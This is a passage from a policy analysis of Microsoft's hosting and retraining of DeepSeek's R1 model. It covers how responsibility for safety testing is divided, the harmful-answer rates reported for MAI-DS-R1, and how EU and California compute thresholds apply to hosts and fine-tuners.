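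| Microsoft (host) | The weights, the code and its own test results | The copy on its servers, the filter, the model's place in the catalog | Inspect the data that DeepSeek trained on |
| Customer | Its own application, its users and what they ask | Instructions to the model, some filter settings, human review | Alter the copy of R1 that Microsoft runs |

A company that hosts a proprietary model usually has a contract with the developer that lets it ask for information or fixes. Microsoft needed no such contract for R1, which DeepSeek released under the MIT licence "as is", without a warranty. If R1 gives dangerous advice to a customer's users, the customer has no warranty from DeepSeek and can rely only on its contract with Microsoft.

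### What Microsoft's terms assign

Microsoft divides its catalog into models that Azure sells directly, which now include R1, and models from partners and the community. Microsoft's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* describes the first group as a "select portfolio" that Microsoft manages itself, with a single license, consistent support and "no third-party dependencies". Microsoft says it has not evaluated the partner and community models. A customer who chooses R1 therefore gets more support from Microsoft, but Microsoft tells customers to run their own evaluations of models in both groups.

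In March 2025 Microsoft wrote that a customer's trust in a model should come partly from "trusted intermediaries like Microsoft", but above all from trust in the model's provider. This advice is hard to apply to R1, since some customers presumably went to Azure because they did not trust DeepSeek.

It makes sense to have customers test the model, because only they know what they will use it for. A bank that builds an assistant for loan applicants can collect realistic questions, run them through the finished application with the filter on, and have staff check the answers for errors and unfair treatment. It can repeat the test whenever the model or the filter changes. But the bank would struggle to repeat Microsoft's general red teaming, and without Microsoft's results it doesn't know which weaknesses to look for.

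Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, left more of the content filtering to the customer. It made R1 available on 30 January 2025, one day after Microsoft, and from March it ran the model as a managed service on Bedrock, its platform for AI applications. Amazon recommended its own filter, Bedrock Guardrails, but customers had to set up a guardrail and connect it to the model. By default, R1 therefore had a filter on Microsoft's serverless endpoint but not on Bedrock.

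### "Harmful side effects"

A host can also alter the model, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee on 8 May 2025 that Microsoft had done so. Senator Jacky Rosen, who had introduced a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices, asked how the United States should approach AI models from adversarial countries. Smith replied that DeepSeek had produced both an app and an open-source model (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*).

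Smith said "we don't allow our employees to use the DeepSeek app" and added that Microsoft had kept it out of its app store. His reasons were "data going back to China" and content that people would associate with "Chinese propaganda". Shibu (2025) reports in *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App* that no Microsoft executive had spoken publicly about the ban before. Microsoft had already warned customers in February that the app's data collection and security practices "may not align with your organizational requirements".

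Smith said of the model that Microsoft had been able to "go in it, analyze it and change the code in the model", as the licence permits, "to remove the harmful side effects".

Microsoft can ban the app and sell the model without contradicting itself, because prompts sent to Azure don't go to China. Smith's second reason, R1's slant on Chinese politics, is harder to dismiss because hosting the model on Azure doesn't remove the slant. Only a change to the model itself would do that, and Smith's answer implied that Microsoft had made one.

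Smith did not say which side effects Microsoft had removed, when, or from which version. "Change the code" is also a loose description, since altering R1's behavior normally means further training. Microsoft declined to give the news site TechCrunch any details and referred it to Smith's remarks, according to the newsletter Duo Discover.

### Microsoft's retrained R1

In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, an altered version of R1 intended to answer questions on subjects the original avoided and to produce less harmful text. According to Microsoft, the training set combined about 350,000 multilingual examples, developed internally on topics where people had reported bias, with 110,000 safety examples from Tulu 3, a public collection. Microsoft used R1 to generate the reasoning and final answers for the questions in both sets, then trained the model further on the results. The model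 card does not explain how Microsoft got good answers on subjects R1 tended to avoid.

Microsoft compared the new model with the original and with R1-1776, a version that the AI search company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. It tested them on 3,300 prompts in 11 languages about blocked topics, and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, the public set from which Cisco drew its 50.

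| Measure | R1 | R1-1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Relevance of those answers (0 to 4) | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful final answers | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Harmful answers: copyright | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Harmful answers: chemical and biological | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Harmful answers: cybercrime | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

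The retraining almost eliminated refusals on blocked topics, and the model scored about the same as before in mathematics and general knowledge. The drop in harmful answers is less impressive than it looks, because the published percentages imply that 39 of the 74 harmful answers it removed were responses to requests for copyrighted text, which made up only 80 of the 320 requests. On the other 240, the rate of harmful answers fell from about 34% to 19%. Cybercrime improved least of the categories in the table, and Azure's filter also does little there.

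These results also provide the Microsoft safety scores for the original R1 that were missing in January. They do not come from the pre-release review, and Microsoft put them on the card for MAI-DS-R1, where a customer reading about R1 would be unlikely to find them. R1's 44.1% is far below the 100% that Cisco reported, probably because Cisco searched for a jailbreak for every request, while Microsoft's description of its test mentions no such search.

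Microsoft warns that, even after the retraining, the earlier limitations "remain, including security considerations", and tells developers to add content filtering and continuous monitoring. Few people seem to have used the model. No company has offered it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, since 12 December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*.

Smith may have been describing MAI-DS-R1, which had come out the month before. Its two aims match his complaint about propaganda and his phrase about harmful side effects. But he did not name it, and he spoke as if Microsoft had changed DeepSeek's model in general. Ubergizmo's *Microsoft bans DeepSeek* (2025) took him to mean that Microsoft had modified R1 before offering it on Azure. The available evidence suggests otherwise. R1 on Azure still refused to discuss Tiananmen Square the day after the launch, and PointGuard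 AI found that the Azure copy behaved much like the downloadable version. Microsoft could have made a smaller change that neither test would reveal. Unless Microsoft explains the remark, customers can't tell whether it applied to the R1 in the catalog.

### A DeepSeek model in Microsoft's own product

In June 2026 Microsoft considered going further and building a DeepSeek model into Copilot Cowork, its AI agent for office work. Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026) reported that the company might use either a version of DeepSeek V4 that it had trained further or another open model. Either would cost less to run than the Anthropic and OpenAI models that then powered Cowork. Agents call a model repeatedly during a task, so heavy users had become expensive to serve. Microsoft told Axios that DeepSeek's model would be optional and run entirely on Azure, and that the company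 had already fine-tuned the model and added safeguards, including changes to reduce bias. It expected to confirm its choice within weeks.

The same day, Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) promised a low-cost model called Cowork 1 and listed "removing model bias" among its selling points. The announcement did not name the underlying model. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft evaluates different open models for Cowork* then reported that the team was looking at several open models besides DeepSeek's. Stan's *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (2026) reported that in July Microsoft began moving some app features to models it had built itself.

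No public announcement appears to confirm that a DeepSeek model ever reached Cowork. In November, Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (2026) listed models from OpenAI and Anthropic as the newest additions. Its section on models mentions neither DeepSeek nor Cowork 1.

The plan would have changed how responsibility was divided between Microsoft and its customers. A customer who uses R1 from the catalog picks the model and builds the application, whereas in Cowork Microsoft builds the application and, by default, a setting called Auto picks the model for each task. Microsoft lets administrators turn off individual models, and it extends its existing data protection commitments to any model it hosts for Copilot. But an office worker who asks Cowork for a budget summary cannot realistically evaluate the model first. If Microsoft also retrained that model, it would be hosting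 the model, modifying it and making the finished product, and most of the reasons for leaving the testing to customers would no longer apply.

### What the law asks of a host

The European Union's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act has no separate category for a company that hosts another company's model. DeepSeek is the provider of R1. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from most of the documentation. Because R1 was on the market before these rules took effect in August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply.

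Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must carry out adversarial testing, which is roughly what Sharma called red teaming. The act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The usual estimate for a language model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. R1's base model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

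6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training R1's base model took a third of the computing needed to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. R1's reasoning training would have had to use twice as much computing as the base model's training to make up the difference, and DeepSeek reports that it took only about 5% as many chip-hours. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

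California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. R1's base model used about a thirtieth of that, and Microsoft did not train it.

Retraining could in principle turn a host into a provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For R1, this would be about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Microsoft has not published how much computing it used for MAI-DS-R1, but the 460,000 training examples allow a rough estimate. At a generous 5,000 tokens each, one pass through them would take about 5 × 10²⁰ operations.

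| Quantity | Operations |
|---|---|
| One pass through the MAI-DS-R1 training set (estimate) | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Modification that would make a host the provider of R1 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| R1's base model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ |

The retraining was therefore some 2,000 times too small, and even ten passes through the data would leave it far short. Yet the retraining changed the model's answers on most blocked topics and halved its rate of harmful answers. The amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety, since a company could remove a model's protections with just as little. The guidelines are not binding, and a court or the Commission could look at other factors. Even a company that becomes a provider in this way is responsible only for its modification.

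Another California law, AB 2013, sets a much lower bar. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a description of their training data, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning, as a developer. In December 2025, three weeks before the deadline, Microsoft (2025) posted a data summary for MAI-DS-R1 that names Microsoft as "Model Developer". Its questions closely follow the law's list, so Microsoft probably posted it to comply with AB 2013. The law does not require anyone to publish safety tests.

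The AI Act still applies to hosts in some cases. If a customer builds R1 into a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, the act requires the system's provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. If Microsoft had put DeepSeek V4 into Cowork, it would have been the provider of that AI system, regardless of who counted as the provider of the model.

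The American rule most relevant to Sharma's post is the long-standing federal ban on deceptive commercial claims, which is not specific to AI. A company that advertises testing must have evidence for the claim when it makes it, but Microsoft does not have to show that evidence to customers.

### Should a host publish its results?

No law required Microsoft to publish the results of its January review, but there is a good case that it should have. Microsoft used the tests to persuade businesses that they could "confidently deploy" R1, and those businesses had no way to check the results. Microsoft could also test the model thoroughly once for everybody, whereas thousands of customers would each have to repeat the work, most of them with less skill. Nobody else was likely to do this for them, since DeepSeek had given the model away and had no obligation to Azure's customers. Publishing results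 is clearly practical too, because Microsoft published them for MAI-DS-R1 within months.

The objection is that these duties belong to the developer and the customer. DeepSeek chose the training data and could have trained R1 to resist jailbreaks, while the customer decides whether the model writes poems or advises patients. A host with thousands of models can't answer for all of them, and if it had to, it might drop the less popular ones. Customers might also treat a good score as a guarantee for untested uses. And if advertising a test meant publishing it, a cautious company could run the test without mentioning it, or not run it at all.

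These are strong reasons not to hold Microsoft responsible for everything R1 does, but weaker reasons for withholding test results it already had. Requiring hosts to publish results only for models whose testing they advertise would affect few entries in the catalog, and scores by category would give attackers little help as long as the host kept the prompts private. Customers would still have to test their own applications, but the scores would help them decide what to test first.

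Published results would be more useful if hosts measured the same things. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found that safety practices differed widely between developers and that there were no commonly adopted standards for deciding when or how to release advanced models openly. In October 2026 Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA released a white paper that could partly address this lack of standards. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents the white paper as a shared taxonomy of risks with evaluations and controls. The white paper is for enterprises that deploy open-weight models, the customers Microsoft already tells to do their own testing.
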